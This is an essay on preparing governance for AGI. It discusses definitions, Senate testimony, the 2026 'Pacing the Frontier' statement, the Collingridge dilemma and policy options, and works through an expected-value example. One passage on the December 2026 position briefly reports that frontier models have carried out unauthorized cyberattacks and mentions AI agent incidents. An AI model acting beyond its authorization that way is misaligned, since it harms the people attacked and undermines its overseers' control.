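# Governing AGI before it arrives: the case for early preparation and how developers, governments and the public can share the work

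## What AGI is, who would have to govern it, and where matters stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. Many researchers, officials and employees of those companies argue that preparation has to start before AGI is built, and that no single group can manage it alone, because the companies understand the systems, governments can make binding rules, and the public will live with the results. A research field now studies this problem. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the field as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people build and use AI, in view of the role advanced systems will play in the world.

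### What the terms mean

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which works in one domain or a few. Seth Baum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018) gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had mastered Go, chess and shogi. That made it more general than most systems of its day, but it had shown its skill only within highly structured board games. An AGI could reason across a wide range of domains, though definitions differ on how wide that range must be and how well the system must reason across it.

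William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that the company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the same hearing, Helen Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, defined it more loosely as AI that is roughly as smart as a human. An essay in TIME a few weeks later defined it as AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another. A model that does most office work better than the staff, but cannot pick up an unfamiliar job in a week as a new recruit can, would not meet the TIME definition. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how much of the economy consists of office work, since nursing and plumbing are economically valuable too.

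Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because there is no accepted way to measure AGI. Toner told the senators that there was no scientifically grounded method for determining how fast development was moving towards AGI, and no neutral way to settle disagreements between experts. Researchers also use related terms with slightly different meanings, such as "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "general-purpose AI system". Toner advised against worrying about the perfect definition, because billions of dollars and thousands of very able people are going into machines that do a growing share of what only humans could once do, and policy can respond to that. This is sound advice for anyone deciding whether to prepare, but it helps less with a law that takes effect at a threshold, because a regulator then has to show that a company has crossed it.

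Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, but this term is also used loosely. An Associated Press report that WPXI carried in December 2026 applied it to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, a much lower bar. The difference between these definitions matters more now that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Current law and policy mostly use two less ambitious terms, "frontier model" and "frontier developer". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Both terms are relative, so the set of models they cover changes with every major release. Baum counted 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2018. In 2024, Toner spoke of a handful of companies with AGI as their explicit goal, and named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic,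 Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Cost probably explains much of the difference, because frontier training took billions of dollars by then.

### What each party has and lacks

Frontier developers know the most about their models. They can run any experiment on a model, see its failures before release and change it. Saunders attached a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to his testimony. In it, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

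Commercial motives discourage candour and caution. Toner described companies under enormous pressure to beat competitors to market and to raise money, and said that at some of them the launch date determined how much safety work got done. Saunders recalled long periods in which he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Both witnesses had left OpenAI after disagreements about how its leaders ran it, which is a reason to discount their accounts somewhat. But senior people who still work at these companies have since described the competitive pressure in much the same terms.

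A developer can promise to test its own models, but only a legislature can make its rivals do the same. Governments lack technical staff and time, however. Toner asked Congress to streamline federal hiring and to fund the agencies with technical roles, but more expertise would not remove every cause of delay. Representative Jay Obernolte holds a graduate degree in AI, yet the 269-page AI bill he drafted with Representative Lori Trahan would still have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Governments are also not neutral. President Trump views the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine for the stock market, according to the report on WPXI.

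The public has little information and no direct authority, but it has a claim to a role in governing AGI because it is exposed to the consequences. Saunders stated a general rule that predates AI, that if a company's product puts everybody in serious danger, citizens and scientists must share in deciding how to avoid or reduce it. In practice, people get a say through opinion polls, in which most Americans say AI development is too fast, and through elections, in which AI is one issue among many. Neither determines what a particular rule should be. It is also unclear whose consent would count, because a model trained in California affects people who cannot vote in the United States.

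### The argument, premise by premise

The case for early and joint preparation runs through many speeches, letters and articles, seldom with its steps laid out. They are roughly these:

1. Developers could build AGI within the next decade or two, and it could do harm on a very large scale.
2. Some of the necessary safeguards take years to build, so work that starts when AGI arrives will start too late.
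3. Developers know most about the systems, but competition and commercial interest keep them from setting adequate limits on their own.
4. Governments can set limits that bind all developers, but they cannot set good ones without information and expertise that the developers hold.
5. The public bears the risks and therefore has a claim to a say. Rules made without it lack legitimacy and may not last.
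6. The three can work together without one of them, most likely the developers, bending the process to its own ends.

Therefore developers, governments and the public should begin preparing together now.

Premises 1 and 2 support acting now, and premises 3, 4 and 5 support acting together. Premise 6 usually goes unstated, but the conclusion fails without it. If working closely with developers mainly gives them influence over the rules, governments would do better to keep their distance. A critic can also accept premises 1 and 2 but oppose acting quickly, because a bad early rule may be hard to undo.

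### Three calls for cooperation, 2018 to 2026

Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, published his article through the World Economic Forum in May 2018, when AGI was still a fringe subject in politics. He acknowledged that Selmer Bringsjord and Drew McDermott held that AI could not outsmart humanity at all, and that Margaret Boden and Oren Etzioni thought human-level AI was possible in the distant future but far too early to worry about. In reply, he compared the risk with that of an asteroid collision. The US Congress has had NASA track large asteroids since the 1990s, although the chance of a collision is about one in 5,000 per century. Baum put the chance of an AGI catastrophe over the coming century as high as one in a hundred, or even one in ten, which is 50 to 500 times the asteroid risk. On this reasoning, premise 1 does not have to be probable to justify some preparation.

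The comparison is weaker than it looks. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, whereas Baum's figures for AGI are a judgement based on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern. Tracking asteroids is also a well-defined job, and nobody in 2018 could say what the equivalent would be for AGI, so his proposals were general. He called for a deeper dialogue between AI developers and policymakers, social scientists and concerned citizens, followed by international standards. Developers would build to those standards but "must not decide alone" what they were. These proposals cover premise 5 and half of premise 3, but he named no institution to carry them out.

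By 17 September 2024, people who had worked inside AI companies were calling for early preparation. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the four witnesses who testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that day: Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google; and David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. Toner said that many scientists and engineers at the leading companies thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it was achievable within one to three. Saunders thought it plausible in as little as three years, or by September 2027. Both concluded that waiting was a mistake, and Toner called a "wait and see" approach totally inadequate while companies kept deploying systems that scientists did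 not understand. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by an observer from Princeton CITP, reports that the witnesses insisted it was not yet too late to act.

Toner's and Saunders's proposals were far more concrete than Baum's. Toner wanted disclosure requirements for developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability for harm, and groundwork for the government to tighten its oversight as the systems advanced. Saunders wanted outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared. Most of these measures would help knowledge flow from companies to government, as premise 4 requires. Saunders affirmed the principle that the public should have a part, but neither he nor Toner proposed a way for citizens to deliberate or decide.

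Senator Josh Hawley observed at the hearing that the witnesses, unlike company executives, had no vested interest in painting a rosy picture. He was right, but people who have resigned in protest are a self-selected group, which limits their evidence. The Hill reported that the *Right to Warn* letter had only 13 signers, six of them anonymous.

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies released a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's site showed 1,171 a day later, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison had quoted 1,324. The named signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

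Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of "automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. They said that companies believe they may be close to automating such research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, which closely matches premise 2.

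The signers also explained that they could not solve the problem themselves because each company, and each country, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even if every company would rather they all slowed than all raced, each gains ground by continuing, whatever the others do. So they all keep going, including those whose staff would like to stop, until someone with authority over the whole group intervenes. On this account, premise 3 no longer depends on greed or bad faith, which makes it harder to dismiss.

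A tally by Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch, reprinted by Mowshowitz, used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were heavily over-represented among the signatories, and xAI was conspicuously absent. The wording was also vague enough to attract people who disagree about a great deal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the opening line, which says a good outcome "is not guaranteed", obscured expert estimates of the chance of civilizational destruction that run from 2 per cent to over 90. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many names. Both can be right, but the vagueness means that the list shows wide agreement on having the option to slow down and very little about when to use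 it.

The *Right to Warn* signers of 2024 were appealing over their employers' heads, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language. The endorsements make the warning more credible as a report of what insiders expect, because it is awkward for a company to advertise that its product may escape control. They also make the statement less useful as an independent check, because the companies helped frame a request that puts the next step on Washington and imposes no duty on themselves. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, did say he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. The statement mentions the public only as "society at large", which may need more time.

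### The position in December 2026

Frontier models now solve long, multistep problems on their own, write much of the code that goes into their successors, and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports the rate as 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the work, but called that number very uncertain.

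Outsiders cannot check the finding. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that competitors could have used it to speed up their own research. METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and companies still decide whether to grant such access (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). This is a clear example of premise 4.

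On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known chart, which measures tasks by how long they take a human, had shown the length of task that models can complete doubling every four months. The update included work that calls for judgement, and the models did poorly on it. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued from internal OpenAI and Google data that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. He used little or no Anthropic data,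 because Anthropic had not released figures of the same quality. Both the alarming and the reassuring evidence therefore consist largely of what companies chose to disclose. A model with such uneven abilities might meet a definition of AGI based on economic value well before it met one that covers every cognitive task.

All seven companies on Toner's list are American, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, only weaker measures. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, a four-page policy framework of March 2026 that imposes no obligations, and voluntary agreements under which a federal centre evaluates models for national security risks. In September 2026, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits.

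Binding rules have come from the states, with frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 3 September, lead sponsors of such laws called the summer's incidents with AI agents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Several bills are circulating in Congress, but members disagree on the core issues, including whether a federal law should displace the state ones. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier model safety from January, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White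 House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

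## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will inherit several bills on frontier AI, along with a dispute over whether AGI is near and what it would do. Legislators have rarely had complete evidence about a new technology, and scholars studied this problem long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. Their main question is whether a government should write rules early, while the technology is still easy to change, or wait until it knows what needs changing.

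### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about those effects and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify the trouble. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

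Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design of cars or how they used them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Today everyone knows the problems, but fixing them means changing the fuel networks, suburbs and working habits that have grown up around the car. He called this entrenchment.

He thought most attempts to escape the dilemma were attempts to predict better, and he considered them hopeless. In the early days of a technology, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone put odds on them. His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo it. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping options open.

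Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge identified features of technologies that are hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A power system of many small plants is easier to correct than one with a few huge plants, though it gives up economies of scale. He also warned that competition can narrow the options, because rivals put their effort into improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

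Frontier AI has several of these marks. Training depends on huge, specialised data centres, and the race between developers narrows the options in the way he described. But a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers far faster than a utility can rebuild a reactor. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall the model. So how correctable AI is depends partly on how developers choose to release it.

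Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, and Croy based his main objection on this. Deciding how much to spend on it requires some estimate of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. Croy thought prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee every effect of the electric car, but they could foresee far more about it than people in 1908 could about the petrol car. Croy's objection is a good one, and it applies to AGI. Anyone who recommends keeping options open should estimate, at least roughly, how likely and how severe the mistakes will be.

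Past regulation has also gone better than the dilemma suggests. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found that rich democracies had controlled many technological risks well. He treats knowledge and control as separate resources, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Regulators could deal with pollution from new kinds of engine because its chemistry was familiar. They caught up even though they usually acted late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

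Parson did not expect AI to be easy to govern. Before today's general-purpose models existed, he listed it among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules based on that name tend to cover harmless activities, miss dangerous ones or become easy to evade. In his account, both knowledge of such technologies and control over them are limited.

### The pacing problem in numbers

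The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law can follow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits the term to work by Marchant and colleagues in 2011 and treats the lag as a structural feature of legal institutions. It differs from Collingridge's problem, in which a government doesn't know what to legislate and wouldn't know even if it could legislate overnight. The pacing problem affects even a government that knows what it wants, because the technology changes while officials draft the law.

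The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. One way to estimate how far AI might advance in that time is METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 40/*d* over 40 months.

METR's original estimate, published in 2025, was that the length of task AI models can handle doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 52-fold over 40 months. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would grow about 1,000-fold. If models could handle a ten-minute task when drafting began, by the time the law took effect they would be able to handle nearly nine hours of work on the slower trend, or about a month of full-time work on the faster one. Each further year of delay would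 multiply the task length by 3.3 on the slower trend or by 8 on the faster one.

People tend to underestimate growth of this kind. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which spent more than a decade predicting that solar power's growth would level off or decline while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 per cent a year. But trends also end, and nobody knows whether this one will hold for another 40 months.

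Even if the trend holds, task length is not a measure of risk. METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and few people would let a model work unsupervised at that success rate. The tests also favour software tasks with answers that a computer can check. The content of a task matters more than its length. Preparing a company's accounts takes days and threatens nobody, while stealing a password may take minutes. Whether anyone comes to harm also depends on who is using the model, what safeguards the developer has added and how well the intended victims can defend themselves. A thousandfold increase in task length could therefore bring much less than a thousandfold increase in danger, or more if a model became able to carry out a whole attack that had previously needed a skilled team.

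The arithmetic does show how outdated a lawmaker's picture of the technology can become. This affects some rules much more than others, since a law against fraud still applies when fraudsters get better tools. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, Winter and Bullock point out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the company's research and equipment, so the two sums are not strictly comparable, but lawmakers would still have had to amend the threshold almost at once.

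The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* includes two complaints about the AI Act, that it took over three years to pass while the technology sped ahead, and that it may have been premature, committing Europe to a course that will not fit the way AI develops. Both can be true if lawmakers settled the details early and then needed years to enact them, so a law's slow passage does not prove that the government should have started earlier.

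### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench a poor rule, but if it waits for proof, it may get that proof only when the harm occurs. The International AI Safety Report, which scientists write for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

Waiting is not neutral, because people with an interest in the outcome influence how everyone reads the evidence in the meantime. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without ruining the stock. Those who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate, so fleets overfish despite the laws against it. AI developers have a similar interest in reassuring estimates of risk, and they hold most of the data.

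Waiting for complete evidence works worst for rare, severe disasters. Parson notes that a few decades of nuclear power without a catastrophe provide little evidence about a risk that might occur once in several centuries, and general-purpose AI has had only a few years. This should also trouble people who are alarmed about AI, because a decade without a catastrophe would not prove them wrong. Evidence of smaller failures is more useful. Airlines and nuclear operators record minor incidents in detail and learn from them how a large accident might begin.

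Sometimes people can pause risky work to assess the danger. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that organisms with recombined DNA might escape and spread. They paused the work while experts assessed the risk, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. Parson allows that the assessment may have been sound or that everyone may have been lucky. The pause was possible because the researchers were a small, close community and relied on public funding, to which agencies could attach conditions. Frontier AI companies are also few, but they rely on private money and are racing each other.

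*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of it. Governments can keep regulation flexible enough to change as they learn more, or they can try to work out early which futures are likely and which rules people would accept in them. Most proposals for AGI combine the two.

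### Four answers

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which companies may build what they like by default, and anyone who wants a new restriction must first make a compelling case that the technology will cause serious harm. Governments would still enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards. The best argument for this is that regulators will be too strict if they hear only from the visible victims of a technology. When a rule prevents a medicine or a cheaper source of power, the people who would have benefited never find out.

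Winter and Bullock reply that this view depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Few libertarians would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might matter as much in war. The reply shows that some regulation will be necessary if AI becomes that powerful. But Thierer's exception for serious harm already allows for that, so the disagreement is over whether a government that had made no preparations could act in time once someone had made a compelling case that AI would cause such harm.

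The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. In its strictest form, nobody may do anything that might endanger the public without first proving it safe. For AI, this could mean a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Winter and Bullock call the strict form bad policy because it doesn't account for the possibility that the regulation does more damage than the risk. The EU uses a milder version, which requires weighing the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to.

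The strongest argument for precaution is that some losses are permanent. If AI could end human life, even a tiny chance of that appears to outweigh any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this in theory but deny that it can guide decisions. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the risk if authoritarian states kept developing AI, and AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the possible benefits could be unlimited too. When the stakes are unlimited on both sides, multiplying them by small probabilities no longer ranks the choices. A more modest argument for precaution still holds. Developers create the risk and have most of the evidence about it, so it is reasonable to make them produce that evidence, whatever standard of proof a government then applies.

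David Guston, a political scientist, developed the idea of anticipatory governance in work on nanotechnology. He wanted societies to build a broad capacity to manage new technologies while that is still possible, through foresight, public engagement and collaboration between social scientists and laboratories. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has its own framework for this, built on guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Its *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* applies the framework to AI. In practice, this includes measures such as a public database of AI incidents, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test products with temporary relief from legal rules while regulators watch. The approach is attractive because harm is easier to prevent than to repair, and because people get a say while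 it can still make a difference.

Winter and Bullock object that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. This is a strong objection to a detailed rule that is right only if a particular forecast comes true, but a much weaker one to the approach that Guston and the OECD describe. Genus and Stirling explain that this approach aims to explore possibilities and explicitly does not make predictions, and an incident database requires no forecast. The framework's real weakness is that a government could adopt all five elements and still not know how much evidence should trigger a restriction, or what to do when innovation and safety conflict.

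Winter and Bullock call their answer "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions: that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years; that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them; that a technology with AI's military uses will inevitably need some government oversight; and that building the capacity for this oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and build up their ability to act by collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, hiring experts, securing laboratories against theft and giving agencies powers they can adapt. The proposal is radical because governments would spend almost without limit on these measures. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and developers could carry on much as before.

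The proposal resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open, but Collingridge wanted the technology itself to stay easy to change, whereas Winter and Bullock keep the law easy to change and let the technology develop. If businesses, hospitals and armies come to depend on AI in the meantime, a government may have every legal power it needs but find those powers too disruptive to use. Of the two problems in Collingridge's dilemma, their plan deals much better with not knowing a technology's effects early on than with the difficulty of changing it once it is entrenched.

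It is also difficult to know when to act. Governments are supposed to act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed to address an intolerable risk, but people disagree about what is clear and what is intolerable. Even the cyberattacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to no federal restriction. Radical optionality doesn't resolve the evidence dilemma, but it leaves governments better informed when they face it.

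Critics who distrust the state worry about the opposite error. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) grants that a libertarian may fear that a government given new powers will imagine reasons to use them, and he does not promise that officials will never abuse them. He expects companies to gain in the long run, because a sudden public demand for regulation would do them less damage if a competent agency answered it. He and Winter also left expanded emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents. A reader of Bullock's article raised the more practical concern that, since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it very difficult to build up an expert staff.

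Winter and Bullock also claim that their measures are the most that is politically achievable for now, so even people who favour much stricter rules should support them. California and New York have passed transparency laws, while a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance. But political attention is scarce, and a legislature that has passed a transparency law may decide that it has dealt with AI. Supporters of strict rules have to judge whether a modest law would lead to a stronger one or take its place.

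### Home taping, reactors and the internet

Each side in this debate points to earlier technologies. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of anticipation gone wrong. Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a limit on copying and to pay royalties to the music industry. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover an early portable MP3 player, because the player took its music from a computer's hard drive.

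The case is a reason not to write rules for one kind of device. It is weak evidence that early rules stifle innovation, since computers and MP3 players flourished anyway. The Act failed because it became irrelevant. A safety rule that failed in the same way would leave the public unprotected while people believed the problem was solved.

Nuclear power is a harder case, because both critics and supporters of precaution can cite it as evidence. Critics of regulation say that excessive rules made reactors too expensive. Winter and Bullock find this at least arguable, and think that more nuclear power would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Parson counts nuclear safety as a success of precaution. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island led to no projected deaths from radiation. The projected number for Fukushima in 2011 also rounds to zero, although the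 evacuation killed about 50 ill and elderly people. Even Chernobyl, with about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected from cancer, killed fewer people than the estimated 13,200 killed by American coal plants in 2010 alone.

Parson attributes nuclear power's safety record to layers of redundant safety measures, a small number of sites with competent operators, and near-universal agreement that the risk needed strict control. He adds that the system may contain more precaution than it needs. Engineers and regulators controlled a danger they could not calculate precisely, but their caution may have led to more deaths from coal than the reactors would ever have caused. However, nobody can observe how many accidents looser rules would have allowed, and cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand also held reactors back. Frontier AI is also concentrated at a small number of sites, but it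 lacks the agreement that strict control is necessary. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. Plants that large and slow to build are hard to correct even when everyone can see the mistake.

The early internet is the favourite example of people who would leave innovators alone, and Winter and Bullock agree that America's hands-off approach has held up better than the home-taping law. That approach still included some legislation. In 1996 Congress deliberately shielded websites from liability for most of what their users post, a choice that later proved very hard to revise. The policy looked like an unqualified success in 2000, but many people now blame social media for harm to teenagers, and the largest platforms have become as entrenched as the car. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that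 recent experience with digital technology proves that merely reacting is not enough.

People chose these cases because they knew the outcomes, so the cases cannot show how often early action succeeds. They suggest that detailed rules about a particular product become outdated, and that heavy precaution can work but has serious downsides. None of them shows a government that built the capacity to regulate, waited, and then used it in time, which is what radical optionality requires.

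### A worked example

Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose an AI disaster would cost society 100 if the state were unprepared and 40 if it were prepared, so preparation saves 60. Building capacity (staff, testing laboratories and reporting channels) costs 1. A rigid rule costs 10, mostly in lost innovation. Assume at first that either the capacity or the rule would save the full 60.

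Society pays for preparation whether or not the disaster comes, but collects the saving only if it does. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected saving is 60 × *p*. Capacity is worth its cost of 1 when *p* is above 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. The rule is worth its cost of 10 only when *p* is above 10/60, or 16.7 per cent. Between those two figures, a sensible government would build capacity but not adopt the rule. Baum gives two figures for the chance of an AGI catastrophe, one in a hundred and one in ten. In this example, neither measure would be worth its cost at the lower figure, and only capacity would be at the higher.

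But capacity helps only if officials notice the danger and politicians act on what they are told. If the probability that they do so in time is *q*, the expected saving from capacity falls to 60 × *p* × *q*. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the expected saving is 6 × *q*, which exceeds the cost of 1 only if *q* is greater than one in six.

| Chance of disaster | Net gain from capacity if the state always uses it | Net gain from the rigid rule | Odds of use at which capacity breaks even |
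|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | −8.8 | 83% |
| 5% | 2 | −7 | 33% |
| 10% | 5 | −4 | 17% |
| 20% | 11 | 2 | 8% |
| 50% | 29 | 20 | 3% |

On these numbers, capacity gains more than the rule at every level of risk, provided that the state always uses it. The rule, however, applies without any further decision. At a 50 per cent chance of disaster the rule gains 20, and capacity gains more than that only if the chance that the state uses it exceeds 70 per cent. Someone who thinks disaster likely and expects governments to hesitate therefore has good reason to prefer the rule. But a rule that aims at the wrong target, as the home-taping law did, would cost 10 and save nothing.

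The stakes matter as much as the odds. If the disaster were a hundred times worse, with preparation saving 6,000 at the same costs, the rule would break even at a chance of 0.17 per cent. Winter and Bullock rely on large stakes when they argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted could still be worth a thousand times its cost. In the original example, a 5 per cent chance of saving 60 is worth 3, three times the cost of capacity. For it to be worth a thousand times the cost, the saving would have to be 20,000 times the cost. That is possible if the disaster is the end of civilization, but the method has to assume stakes that large and cannot establish them.

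The example separates disagreements that people often confuse, though it does not establish which number is right. Two people can agree about the chance of disaster and still disagree about the cost of a rule or the competence of the state. The stalled AI bills in the House suggest that *q* may be the weakest number in the United States. Any effort to build capacity there would also have to make that capacity more likely to be used.

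### The case against planning for AGI

Sceptics object to making AGI the focus of government preparation. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, starts with the lack of a definition. When the journalist Ezra Klein and the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan discussed AGI, its meaning shifted several times before they settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that this could apply to a calculator. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has proposed defining AGI as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed one smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Because the definition is so loose, a company can present almost any product as a step towards AGI.

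The lack of a clear definition of AGI would be a problem for a ban or licence tied to the term, but not for reporting duties, model testing or hiring. Winter and Bullock avoid the problem by defining transformative AI by its effects on society, although this definition can confirm that such AI has arrived only after those effects have occurred.

Salvaggio also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents who doubted scaling could still expect AGI by another route. The survey also dates from early 2025 at the latest, and models have improved a great deal since. It is reasonable evidence that experts disagreed at that time, but a poor guide to how long governments have now.

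A more political objection is that forecasts of AGI serve the companies that make them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which soon ends in success or disappointment, from "deep hype", which places its promises so far in the future that nobody can check them. He argues that deep hype keeps investors paying, makes regulation seem obsolete to officials, and makes private companies seem the rightful guardians of humanity's future. His evidence, statements by leading figures in AGI, shows how such promises can influence an audience. It cannot show that the promises are false, because a claim that helps raise money may still be accurate.

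Lazar similarly replies that we can ask what would follow if AI gained a certain ability without endorsing a company's claim that it soon will. He adds that an accurate description of AI's recent progress may sound like hype. When a company has a stake in a forecast, governments have good reason to verify it independently, which requires the access and expertise that Winter and Bullock want them to acquire. Belsunces Gonçalves's worry remains strongest where companies help write the public's requests, as OpenAI did with the *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

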